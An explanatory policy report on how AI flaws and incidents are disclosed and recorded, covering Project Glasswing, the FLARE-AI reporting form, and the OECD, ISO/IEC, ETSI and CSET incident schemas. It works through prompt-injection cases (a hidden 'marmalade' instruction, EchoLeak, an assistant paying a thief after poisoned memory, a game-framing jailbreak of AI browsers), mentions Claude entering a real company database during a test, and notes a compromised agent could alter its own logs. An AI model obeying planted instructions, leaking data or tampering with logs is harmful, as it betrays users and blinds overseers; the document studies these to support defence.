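PHP has paid developers who could drop everything else to deal with one urgent flaw, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who can now receive hundreds of AI-generated findings at once. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude Mythos model to look for flaws in other people's software. Within a few months the model had flagged 23,019 possible issues in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of those issues high or critical in severity.

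Anthropic and six outside security firms reviewed 1,752 of the serious findings and confirmed that more than 90% were real, Help Net Security reports. At about the same time, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 flaws as high or critical in severity, but maintainers had patched only 97, according to The Next Web.

The true number of fixes may be different. Five months on, the security firm VulnCheck found many discrepancies in the project's public ledger, which still covered only a small fraction of the findings. A maintainer may also fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had already called it "a big problem" that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its results (Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unfixed, but Anthropic could, without naming the software, publish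 how long each report has been waiting.

Large vendors have coped better. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and The Next Web notes that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches. Small projects cannot speed up as easily. Daubois explains that ruling out an AI-written report of a crash that does not reproduce takes as long as confirming a real flaw. His team uses AI to group reports with the same cause, but a person still makes every decision.

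### What a deadline would have to allow for

Finders commonly keep a new flaw private for 90 days. The PHP fix took 71 days from Calif's report, even with a funded team working full time, so a much shorter deadline would have exposed users before distributors were ready. But Chainguard found the same flaw in one night. No single deadline gives defenders enough time and also stays ahead of attackers who use AI.

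A baseline could keep 90 days as the default and set shorter deadlines for the steps before the fix. It might give a vendor a few days to confirm that a person has read the report, and perhaps two weeks to tell deployers about any step that would protect them in the meantime. PHP published such advice for its follow-up flaw in October before it had a patch. The vendor of the accountancy assistant could block hidden text within days, even if the developer needed months to retrain the model.

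The parties must also agree in advance on what ends the private period early and who decides. Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about whether the attacks were real and whether Chainguard had told the right people. A rule might require evidence of a successful attack or a public description detailed enough to reproduce one. The decision could be left to a named coordinator who can reach everyone in the group within an hour or so. Since members may disagree about the evidence, the group would also need an emergency plan for releasing whatever fixes are ready.

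When a flaw appears in only some attempts, someone has to define what "fixed" means. If an assistant leaked files in 15% of attempts, the vendor and the finder could agree on a target, such as leaks in fewer than 1% of 1,000 attempts using new variations of the attack. If the vendor has not met the target by the deadline, it would publish the remaining rate and the precautions deployers should take, while the finder withholds the exact text of the attack. If other vendors' models share the flaw, the finder might have to withhold the text longer, until those vendors have had a chance to respond.

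Deadlines must also account for volume. If Anthropic published every flaw that was still open after 90 days, it could give attackers thousands of targets at once. If it waited indefinitely, users would not learn which software was at risk, and other people with similar models might find the same flaws. A company that reports flaws in bulk could agree with each project on how many to send per month, send the most dangerous first, and start the 90 days for each flaw only when it sends the report. It could also be required to reproduce every flaw before reporting it and attach a tested patch where it can, since it has far more computing power and staff than the volunteers who receive the reports.

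## Can one report reach every organisation that a flaw affects?

One AI flaw can affect many vendors, and none of them can start fixing it until they are told about it. In the summer of 2026, the security company LayerX disclosed a trick that worked on several web browsers with built-in AI, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. An attacker could get the model behind the browser to act as if it were playing a game, and the browser might then stop following its safety rules and try to hack a website. According to Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, LayerX said the companies had fixed the problem.

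The same flaw can affect several vendors' products because they contain the same model, or because separate models have the same weakness. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that an attack on one system will probably work on another. They estimate that a responsible finder might want to tell a dozen organisations, and that filling in all the forms could take a day or more.

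Lauren McIlvenny, who advised on the FLARE-AI project, told Carnegie Mellon University that someone who spots a problem in one model isn't checking every vendor's models for the same weakness. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre says that people who find a flaw commonly either email the developer, and the report disappears, or post the flaw on social media.

FLARE-AI is a free, open-source website meant to replace the dozen forms with one.

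### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Before designing the site, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, using versions from between July 2025 and January 2026. AI developers run four of them, and CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE run three more. Another three, AVID, AIID and AIAAIC, are public databases of AI flaws or incidents. The other two are 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws, and the OECD's proposed framework, which does not yet have a public form.

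| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with other organisations | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI bounty) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content reports) | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
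| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIID | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the 12 systems, eight have some process for coordinating with other organisations, nine offer a route to publication, and only three allow anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues identified five problems that any replacement would have to solve.

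Someone reporting a flaw first has to find the right form. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and more still did not know about those run by CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. The person then has to work out what each reporting system accepts. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty programme, and OpenAI's two forms can cover the same problem. The databases also sort harms into different categories, which makes their records hard to combine.

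The third problem is that the forms collect different information. The number of fields ranges from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE's, but MITRE's form captures only 19 kinds of information, compared with 11 on the Bugcrowd form. Most systems record a model's name but have no dedicated field for its version or for how the user accessed it.

Fourth, reports tend to stay with the organisation that receives them. The table's "yes" entries for coordination can mislead, because although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a process for sharing some reports, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share them with competitors. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a field for whether the flaw is already public, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

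The fifth problem is material that is illegal even to possess, especially images of child sexual abuse. Only one of the 12 systems, AIID, gives guidance on such material.

### What finders and recipients asked for

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including 14 academics, nine people from AI developers and three from bug bounty platforms. The experts disagreed about the length of the form and about what belonged on it. Developers wanted a way to identify the exact session in which a flaw appeared, so they could look it up in their logs. They also wanted to know the finder's country, partly because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Security researchers wanted an "unknown" option, since a finder may not know which model a product contains.

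The draft form asked for the cause of a flaw, such as the training data or the product's hidden instructions, but academics pointed out that people outside the company may have no way to know it. They also wanted separate ratings for harm to one person and harm to society, because flattery that does little damage in one conversation may do a great deal across millions.

Anonymity caused another conflict because it protects finders who fear retaliation but prevents vendors from asking them follow-up questions. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional and explains why they help.

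Most participants in the consultation came from North America and Europe, and none of the seven developers was Chinese. A flaw shared by Claude and Gemini might also affect models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, so those companies would also need a way to receive reports.

### From three questions to a finished report

The FLARE-AI form has eight steps. The first consists of three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the normal process. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types:

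| | Harm has occurred | No harm so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone could exploit it on purpose** | Security incident | Vulnerability |
| **No malicious use** | Real-world incident | Hazard |

This means finders do not need to know the difference between a hazard and a vulnerability before they start. Their answers also determine which questions come later. For example, someone reporting a hazard is not asked about an attacker's methods.

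In the second step, the finder gives any contact details and selects the affected systems. Later steps cover the flaw's impact, a description, how to reproduce it, supporting files and plans for publication. Longpre and colleagues changed the form so that finders choose the type of impact before they write the description, because they wanted the categories to guide the writing. The site also links to the selected vendor's policies, which helps the finder identify a rule that the flaw may break. The form has 17 to 30 fields, depending on the answers, and only six are compulsory.

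In the eighth step, the finder downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The site suggests developers, coordinators and databases based on her earlier answers. By default, the site keeps no copy of the report. A finder who prefers to contact everyone herself can use the downloaded file.

The file is in JSON, a text format that labels every piece of information, so a vendor's software can read the severity or the model version without anyone retyping it. A second version, in JSON-LD, links the labels to shared definitions, so software can match records of the same model in two databases. FLARE-AI can also convert a report into the formats that organisations such as CERT/CC already use.

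The labels in a machine-readable report can omit systems that the flaw affects. Longpre and colleagues give an example report about someone copying part of OpenAI's models. It lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected system, but its description also gives results for ada and babbage. The report would still reach OpenAI, which owns all three models. If a report covered several companies' models, a missing label could mean that one company never hears about the flaw.

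### One flaw in three models

Suppose a researcher hides an instruction in a web page telling any AI assistant that reads it to end its summary with the word "marmalade", and Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all do so. The word is harmless, but an attacker could instead hide an instruction to send the user's files somewhere. The researcher wants to tell Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the flaw.

If she files separately, she has to complete three forms with 17 or 18 required fields in total, assuming OpenAI accepts the report through Bugcrowd. FLARE-AI has one form with six required fields, which would save her two forms and 11 or 12 required fields. The proportional saving is smaller if she fills in every field, because the three separate forms have 26 to 39 fields in total and FLARE-AI has 17 to 30. If she also wants to tell CERT/CC, whose form has 13 required fields, the saving rises to three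 forms and 24 or 25 required fields.

On the site, she answers that no harm has occurred, that someone could misuse the flaw, and that it involves no abuse material. These answers make her report a vulnerability report. She selects the three assistants, describes the hidden instruction, and notes how often each one obeyed it. Last, she keeps the three developers and CERT/CC as recipients and removes the public databases until there is a fix. Each recipient would then get the same file, by email or through a direct connection between computer systems.

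Delivery should eventually work that way, but when Zhu and colleagues launched the site on 1 July 2026, it was a working demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the rest, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. If none of the three vendors was connected and each insisted on its own form, the researcher would have to complete four forms with 23 or 24 required fields, more than if she had not used FLARE-AI.

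A researcher who sends one shared report to every affected organisation might lose money. Some vendors pay bounties only for reports submitted through their own platforms, so under a shared baseline, vendors would need to accept shared reports as valid bounty claims.

### Who has agreed to receive reports

Longpre and colleagues developed the FLARE-AI form with CERT/CC, MITRE, AIID, Hugging Face, the OECD and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several of these organisations have committed to connect to it. The others may not accept reports through it, because helping to design the form did not commit them to do so.

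FLARE-AI has a working connection to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC specialists review each report from FLARE-AI and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products. The specialists can also issue CVE identifiers.

This connection may matter more than any direct link to a vendor. FLARE-AI's automatic routing depends on which systems the finder selects, so it cannot warn a company she did not think of. CERT/CC's staff can look for other products with the same weakness. In the marmalade case, they could test more assistants or ask their vendors to, and they could contact Anthropic, Google and OpenAI even if none of them had connected to the site. The older proposal for a Disclosure Coordination Center would give an organisation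 this job for AI flaws in general.

There is little evidence yet on how well FLARE-AI works. In the consultation, security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They found some terms confusing, and the form lacked "unknown" options and a place to explain an uploaded file. The developers fixed these problems. The sessions show that experienced finders could use the form, but they did not measure whether people report more flaws with it or whether vendors fix those flaws sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions, and a comparison with existing systems, to future research. They also designed the form for ordinary users, who may find it harder to use than the security researchers did.

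### More reports, and more bad ones

Making reports easier to send also makes bad reports easier to send. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that schemes like FLARE-AI have to cope with large numbers of reports, many of them not serious. In August 2026, a mass of machine-written reports at Apple hid a valuable flaw in macOS, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026).

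A shared channel multiplies the time organisations lose to worthless reports. If it takes half an hour to rule one out, sending it to 12 organisations wastes six hours, though its author may have generated it in a minute. Security researchers in the consultation also expected many near-copies of the same report with slightly different prompts. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, which would help identify duplicates but not flaws that an AI model has made up.

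A coordinator could check each report once on behalf of all the vendors. That would save them work, but if the coordinator's team were small, an urgent report could wait behind a hundred bad ones. As a compromise, reports from finders with a good record could go straight to the vendors, and the coordinator could check the rest first. New finders would face delays until they had built up a record, and anonymous finders might always face them.

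### Leaks and illegal material

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Keeping no copies on the site reduces this danger, but every recipient still has a copy of the report. If each of 12 recipients independently had a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%. The PHP leak happened in a disclosure group of nearly 100 vendors.

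Some recipients need the report sooner than others. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, reports that OpenAI drew on the PHP case for a five-stage plan for handling flaws found with AI. Under that plan, a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. A flaw shared by three companies' models has no single maintainer, so a coordinator would have to set the order. The coordinator could tell the three developers first, then the companies whose products contain their models, and the public databases last. FLARE-AI's design allows for part of this, because it gives developers the technical details and databases only public information.

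Some flaws do not need secrecy. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the AI research organisation Transluce gives developers advance notice of a flaw if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a feasible technical fix exists. These flaws include universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. Transluce puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. A shared channel could use a similar test, so that a report of biased answers does not face the same restrictions as a report of a way to steal files.

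Reports of child sexual abuse material need stricter handling, because a finder who attaches evidence may commit a crime by sending it, and 12 recipients may commit one by storing it. FLARE-AI therefore refuses these reports and directs the finder to the proper authorities. This protects the finder and the recipients, but the developer of the image generator, and others whose systems have the same flaw, may not learn of it through FLARE-AI.

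Child safety organisations proposed a way around this. The finder would send the evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, and then file a second report that named only the model and the type of risk. The second report would contain no images or prompts, and perhaps no free text. A baseline could adopt this approach if lawyers in each country confirmed that the second report was legal to send.

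### Nobody has to act on a report

A vendor could receive the marmalade report in a readable format and still ignore it, because FLARE-AI is voluntary for both sides. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination, not for meeting legal reporting duties.

The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give shared reporting government support without changing this. NIST already runs a national database of software vulnerabilities, and the bill would have it set up similar processes for AI, according to Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on it, and the definition of a flaw in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) is almost the same as the group's. The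 amendment adds that a flaw need not involve malicious intent or harm.

Under the amended bill, NIST would develop common definitions, ways to rank flaws by severity, and a national database, which a university or research institution could run. NIST would also have to consider making the data machine-readable and compatible with existing systems. But reporting would be voluntary, and vendors would have no duty to respond. Ghosh, a lead developer of FLARE-AI, and his colleagues told Knight that the bill would encourage companies to fix flaws and let users compare the safety of different systems. That depends on how much the public could see, which the bill leaves largely to NIST.

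The government's existing clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is not an obvious substitute. It takes in vulnerabilities "from across industries and sectors", according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. But the order behind it, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes its work as finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches, and a model's biased answers are not a software vulnerability.

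A baseline could go further than the bill by setting a minimum response. Besides confirming that a person had read the report, each vendor would state whether its product was affected and whether it had fixed the flaw, was still working on it or had decided not to fix it. FLARE-AI is already designed to send status updates to the finder and the coordinator, so this would add little work for a connected vendor. The coordinator could publish the answers once secrecy was no longer necessary. If Anthropic and Google had fixed the marmalade flaw and OpenAI had not replied, customers could see that.

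## What should an incident report contain?

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, unlike a flaw report, which describes what could. Suppose the hidden instruction has worked, and the accountancy firm's assistant has sent a client's tax records to a stranger. A regulator, the assistant's vendor and other firms with the same assistant each need different details of the leak. A reporting schema, a fixed list of fields that everyone fills in when reporting an incident, lets them count and compare similar cases, which they couldn't do with free-form letters.

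The OECD and ETSI have each published a schema meant for wide use, and ISO and the IEC are drafting one. The ISO/IEC and ETSI schemas are both based on the OECD's. Together, these schemas have many fields for describing harm, but few for how an attacker got in and even fewer for the steps an AI agent took.

### The OECD's 29 criteria

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's list of 29 fields, or "criteria", for an incident report. They began with 88 candidates from four sources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its portal of product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor (which collects cases from the news) and the independent AI Incident Database. They included ten because these appeared in at least three of the four sources, then added 19 more to supply details that the ten left out.

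| Group | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is reporting; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; system name and version; developer or deployer |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system wrongfully, and how |
| People and planet | – | Groups affected; effect on human rights; AI principles involved |
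| Economic context | – | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | – | Link to the training data |
| AI model | – | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems |
| Task and output | – | Task; maximum level of autonomy |
| Other | – | Action taken; steps to reproduce; anything else |

Seven required fields make the form quick to complete, which suits a schema that anyone should be able to use. But a valid report can omit the date, the country and the name of the AI system. The accountancy firm could report that "an AI assistant" leaked tax records, and the vendor might never learn that the assistant was its own.

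Perset and colleagues allow other organisations to make more fields compulsory. A baseline for companies could require the date, the developer, and the product's name and version, and accept "unknown" as an answer. A vendor or deployer usually knows these facts already, so the extra work would be small.

The form also has only one date. Working out how long OpenAI and Anthropic took to tell people in 2026 also required the dates when somebody detected the incident, when the affected party heard about it, and when it became public. If every report included those dates, a regulator could compare companies' delays without reconstructing each case from press releases.

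The options for how the AI system relates to the incident also have a gap. They include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, human error and intentional misuse. Claude was a direct cause when it entered a real company's database during a test, but so would be an agent whose operator had told it to break in. A reader who wanted to count control incidents would therefore have to read every description.

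### The ISO/IEC draft

In spring 2025, the OECD asked the ISO/IEC committee on AI to turn its framework into an international standard, according to *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, Garris's slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop. Garris edits the draft, which as of the workshop had 36 data elements in five categories: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, analysis of the incident, and other matters. The largest category was the one on the incident, which describes the harm. The drafters are trying to keep the standard compatible with the OECD framework, so that a report written for one should fit the other.

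ISO aims to publish the standard in October 2027. Its project page, *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, still listed the standard at stage 20.00 in June 2026. A working group has produced a draft, and the standard has three more drafting stages to pass.

The draft covers only the contents of a report. Garris explains that it does not specify which incidents to report, who must report them, or to whom. Two companies could therefore use the same form and still disagree about whether to report an incident. Leaving these rules out is reasonable because countries will set different duties, but a baseline would have to include them.

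An organisation also does not have to prove that the AI system caused the incident before reporting it. BSI's *Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, the British standards body's notice of the original proposal, leaves that question to the authorities. The accountancy firm could therefore report the leak on the day it found the records missing, even if the vendor needed another month to find out why the assistant had sent them.

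### ETSI's directory and form

ETSI published two technical specifications in March 2026 for what it calls the AI Common Incident Expression. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a directory for finding incident databases, specifications and other directories, not an incident form. Each entry has five required fields (the format version and the resource's type, name, address and contact) and two optional fields (access restrictions and further remarks).

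Anyone can host a copy of the directory and exchange entries with other hosts, so no central body has to run it. ETSI took this design from Global CVE, a decentralised system for numbering software vulnerabilities. A vendor in Japan could use the directory to find a Dutch database of AI incidents, but would still have to interpret its records.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) supplies a common format for those records. It uses the OECD's 29 fields and adds one for the version of the format. The version field is compulsory, as are the seven fields that the OECD requires. The fields are in JSON, so software can read them.

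ETSI's published JSON has missing commas and placeholder web addresses, so a programmer would have to correct it before any software could use it. The main text describes one compulsory field as a link to supporting material, but the JSON annex describes it as the name of the organisation behind the AI system, so two companies could follow the specification and fill in the field differently. The list of severity levels repeats "incident" and omits the OECD's top level, "disaster". ETSI could correct all of this in a short revision, and should do so before anyone builds on the specification.

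The European Commission has published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents under the AI Act, along with a template. It says it aims to align the guidance with the OECD framework.

### CSET's components for compulsory reports

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists what an incident report should contain when the law requires organisations to report. Dixon and Frase examined 12 databases and documents on AI incidents and risks, none of which covered everything they considered necessary. Coverage of technical details and severity was weakest, partly because most of the databases rely on news stories.

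Their list has nine components: the type of event, the type of harm, its mechanism, its severity, technical information, the context, the people and organisations involved, the response, and the ethical impact. The types of harm come from the OECD. Three other parts go further than the OECD's list and would help a security team.

The mechanism component separates technical causes, such as a vulnerability or poisoned training data, from other causes, such as weak governance or a user's deliberate abuse. The context component includes the safeguards in place before the incident, which shows other organisations which safeguards not to rely on. For technical information, AI companies would attach their standard documentation on the system, the model and the training data. In the accountancy case, that documentation would identify the underlying model, which the firm might not know.

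Much of this information is unavailable on the first day. Dixon and Frase therefore want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does for transport accidents. Even without such an agency, a baseline would need to let organisations add to their reports as they learn more.

### Severity and near misses

The schemas differ most in how they treat events that nearly caused harm. A dash in the table marks information that is not established.

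| Schema | Status | Fields | Required | Severity | Label for a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Published February 2025 | 29 | 7 | Five levels, from hazard to disaster | Hazard |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Draft | 36 | – | – | Incident |
| ETSI part 1 | Published March 2026 | 7, per directory entry | 5 | None | None |
| ETSI part 2 | Published March 2026 | 30 | 8 | Four levels, without disaster | Hazard |
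| CSET | Proposal, January 2025 | 9 components | All, where reporting is compulsory | Seven factors | Near miss |

Suppose that in one year the accountancy firm's assistant leaks records twice, a filter stops another 30 leaks, and the firm's staff find five weaknesses that nobody has exploited. Under the OECD's definitions, the firm has had two incidents and 35 hazards. Under the ISO/IEC draft, which counts an event that "can result in harm" as an incident, it has had at least 32 incidents. Under CSET's definitions, it has had two incidents and 30 near misses, and it would not have to report the five weaknesses.

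CSET's version is the most useful of these. Dixon and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. The car has made the same mistake as one that causes a crash, so a report of it has much the same value, and it may also show what prevented the harm. Hazards, by contrast, are so numerous that compulsory reporting could overwhelm whoever received the reports.

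A baseline can be set before the standards bodies agree on terms. Its form could have two questions, one on whether an unsafe event happened and one on whether it caused harm. Software could then use the answers to assign the right label under each schema.

A single severity label helps a recipient sort reports quickly, but it hides the reasons for the choice. Two companies might both choose "incident", one for a leak that affected a single client and the other for a leak that affected 10,000. CSET's seven factors record those reasons, including how many people the harm reached, how long it lasted, and whether the victims can be restored to their previous position. Dixon and Frase do not combine the factors into a score. In a first report, the number of people affected and whether the incident is ongoing would give a recipient more information than a label.

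### What defenders need to know

An incident report should explain what caused the harm as well as describe it, so that other potential targets can tell whether they are at risk. Suppose a client's tax records leak from a firm that uses an AI assistant. The harm to the client is the same whether a criminal stole an employee's password or the assistant obeyed an email from a stranger. If a password was stolen, the firm has to change its passwords, but if the assistant obeyed the email, every firm that uses it is exposed.

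*When it comes to AI incidents* warns that this gap could stop security professionals from adopting the OECD framework. The gap exists partly because none of the framework's four sources is a catalogue of security vulnerabilities. A reporter can still describe an attack in the fields for wrongful use, steps to reproduce or general description. But these fields are free text and two are optional, so nobody could reliably search a thousand reports for attacks that began with an email.

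Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a schema specifically for attacks on AI systems. They asked 12 industry experts what such a report should contain, compared the answers with existing databases and model documentation, and arrived at more than 25 questions. Besides identifying the AI system and the harm, a reporter would state:

- the attacker's intent and the type of attack
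- the part of the system that the attacker targeted, and the access they had to it
- the root cause
- the defences in place at the time
- whether the attack really happened or came from a test
- whether it could work on other AI systems

Three of the authors tried a draft of the form on incidents from existing databases. Their answers mostly matched, but they disagreed about how to classify harm and whether an attack would work elsewhere. A company reporting its first incident would probably find those questions even harder, so the form would need guidance and examples.

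Another problem is the length of Bieringer and colleagues' list, which they concede is an ideal and not a minimum. Some answers may also never become available, so "unknown" has to be an acceptable answer, or people will guess. For example, a victim can often work out which data an attacker took, but not whether the attacker meant to sell it or was only testing the method.

ETSI acknowledges that safety and security need different information and plans a third part of its specification, a "Security Container", which does not appear to have been published yet. Garris compares the ISO/IEC draft with the CVE Program and MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attack techniques, but presents the draft as a complement to them. The draft would describe the AI system and the harm, and leave describing the attack to the security catalogues.

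That arrangement could work if every report of an attack included the CVE number of the weakness and the ATLAS number of the technique, where these exist. Readers could then look up the technical details, and the form would need only two extra fields. Without these numbers, the harm and the attack would be recorded in separate databases with no link between them.

Staff may also discover late that an incident was an attack. The accountancy firm might first assume that its assistant attached the wrong file, then find the hidden text in the email a week later. *When it comes to AI incidents* calls for a clear path from a safety report to a security report. The simplest version would let the firm open the security questions in its existing report instead of filing a second one, which somebody might count as a separate incident.

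### Recording an agent's actions in order

Bieringer and colleagues did not design their questions for AI agents, a gap that Pustozerova and colleagues try to fill in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. Its two editorial authors combined contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry, each writing on their own specialism. Pustozerova and colleagues describe no interviews, survey or vote, and note that the contributors do not necessarily endorse every part. Frase, one of the contributors, also co-wrote CSET's earlier list, and three others co-wrote the questions by Bieringer and colleagues. The proposed fields rest on informed opinion, and nobody has yet shown that reports containing them lead to better repairs.

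The central argument is still persuasive. A report on an image classifier's mistake may need only the image and the wrong answer, but an agent takes many steps, and each can look harmless. Suppose the accountancy firm's assistant can also make payments. On Monday it reads an email in which a thief claims that a supplier has changed banks, and it saves the new account number in its memory. On Thursday a partner asks it to pay the supplier, and it sends £8,000 to the thief. The payment record shows a normal payment that a partner requested, so an investigator would need the whole sequence to see the fraud.

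Pustozerova and colleagues list 17 elements that a report on an agent should cover. Several concern what the agent read and wrote, including its memory and the origin of any outside data. In the payment case, the firm could use these to trace the account number back to Monday's email. It could then search for other payments that relied on the same entry, and delete the entry before the assistant used it again.

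The report would list the tools the agent used, with the instructions it sent and the responses it received, to show what happened. It would also list all the tools available to the agent, to show how much damage was possible. The two lists can differ a good deal. Pustozerova and colleagues compare them to permissions on Android phones, where apps often request more than they use.

An incident report should record the agent's permissions and any delegation, to show on whose authority it acted. The assistant may have paid the thief using the partner's permissions or its own account, and it may have passed the task to a second agent that handles payments. If its own account had no spending limit, the firm needs to set one, but it is a more serious problem if the agent got around an existing limit.

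A report also needs two entries for autonomy, one for how much the design allowed and one for how much the agent had at the time. If the partner saw the new account number and pressed "approve", the approval screen may need a clearer warning. If the assistant paid without asking, the firm may want to require approval for new accounts. The OECD's form has a field only for the maximum level of autonomy, which would be the same in both cases.

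When several agents work together, the report should also cover the messages between them, because the combination may fail even if each agent works as intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged far too many messages for anyone to read in a report. Raw logs can also be hard to interpret. A log might record only where on a web page an agent clicked, when the reader needs to know that it clicked "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues leave to further research how to handle the volume of data and how to translate it into readable events.

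Their list is for attacks on agents, but they suggest it might also work for incidents that agents cause, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic. That seems right, because an investigator needs the same sequence of steps in both cases and may need to see it before deciding which kind of incident it was.

### EchoLeak, as if someone had exploited it

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works with a company's email and documents. Researchers showed that an outsider could email an employee instructions that Copilot would read while working for that employee, and that sensitive information could then leave the company without the employee knowing. Suppose a criminal had used the flaw to steal a company's payroll file.

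The table shows which schemas would record the main facts. "Yes" means the schema has a suitable field, "partly" means a broader field could hold some of the information, and "no" means the fact would appear only if the reporter mentioned it in a general description.

| Fact | OECD and ETSI part 2 | CSET | Bieringer and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay details leaked | Yes, required | Yes | Yes | No |
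| The product was Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes, optional | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| The attacker wanted to steal data | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| The attacker needed only to send an email | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| The attack exploited a known type of weakness | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Certain defences were in place | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Copilot read the email, then the payroll file | No | No | No | Yes |
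| Copilot used the employee's permissions | No | No | Partly | Yes |

If the ISO/IEC draft stays compatible with the OECD's form, it should record at least as much. Garris describes the draft as strong on harm and on the AI system, so the rows about the attacker are most likely to stay weak.

No single schema covers the whole case. Combining the OECD's list with the two security lists would cover it, but would produce more than 70 fields, including duplicates. Few companies would complete such a form during an emergency. A better form would start with a few core questions for everyone, then show questions about attackers only if someone attacked the system, and those about agents only if an agent was involved. FLARE-AI's form for reporting flaws already adapts to the finder's answers.

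The company would know whose pay details were in the file, and Microsoft would know how Copilot had processed the email. Each could fill in its own part of the report if both parts carried the same incident number. Part 1 of ETSI's specification defines such an identifier, but the form in Part 2 has no field for it. Adding one would take almost no effort and would help avoid counting the same theft twice.

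### Private data and attacks on the reporting system

A full record of the EchoLeak attack would contain the employee's emails, the payroll file and possibly Microsoft's trade secrets. Sending it to a dozen recipients could cause a second leak. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence an organisation should keep from the information it should disclose. Their list of elements includes the authentication tokens an agent used. A token can work like a password, so the report should identify it without reproducing it.

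They also recommend that standard reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough that each covers several cases. This conflicts with the OECD and ETSI forms, which require a free-text description. Investigators need a narrative because they could not tell from categories alone how Monday's email led to Thursday's payment. A baseline could restrict the narrative to the vendor and the authorities, and make only the categories public.

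Even totals for broad categories can reveal whether a particular company has reported an incident. Suppose a database publishes a category's total only when the category has at least five reports. A company with only one rival in a small market could file four false reports in the category that matches that market. If the total then appears, the rival has probably reported something. Checking who files each report would make this harder, but it would also discourage people who want to report anonymously.

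Pustozerova and colleagues describe several other ways to attack a reporting system, which they present as hypothetical risks to study. An attacker who knows which fields a report contains could design an attack that leaves no trace in any of them. A compromised agent could alter its own logs, so the logs need to be stored where the agent cannot change them. An attacker might also break into a company mainly to make it reveal confidential details in the report the law requires.

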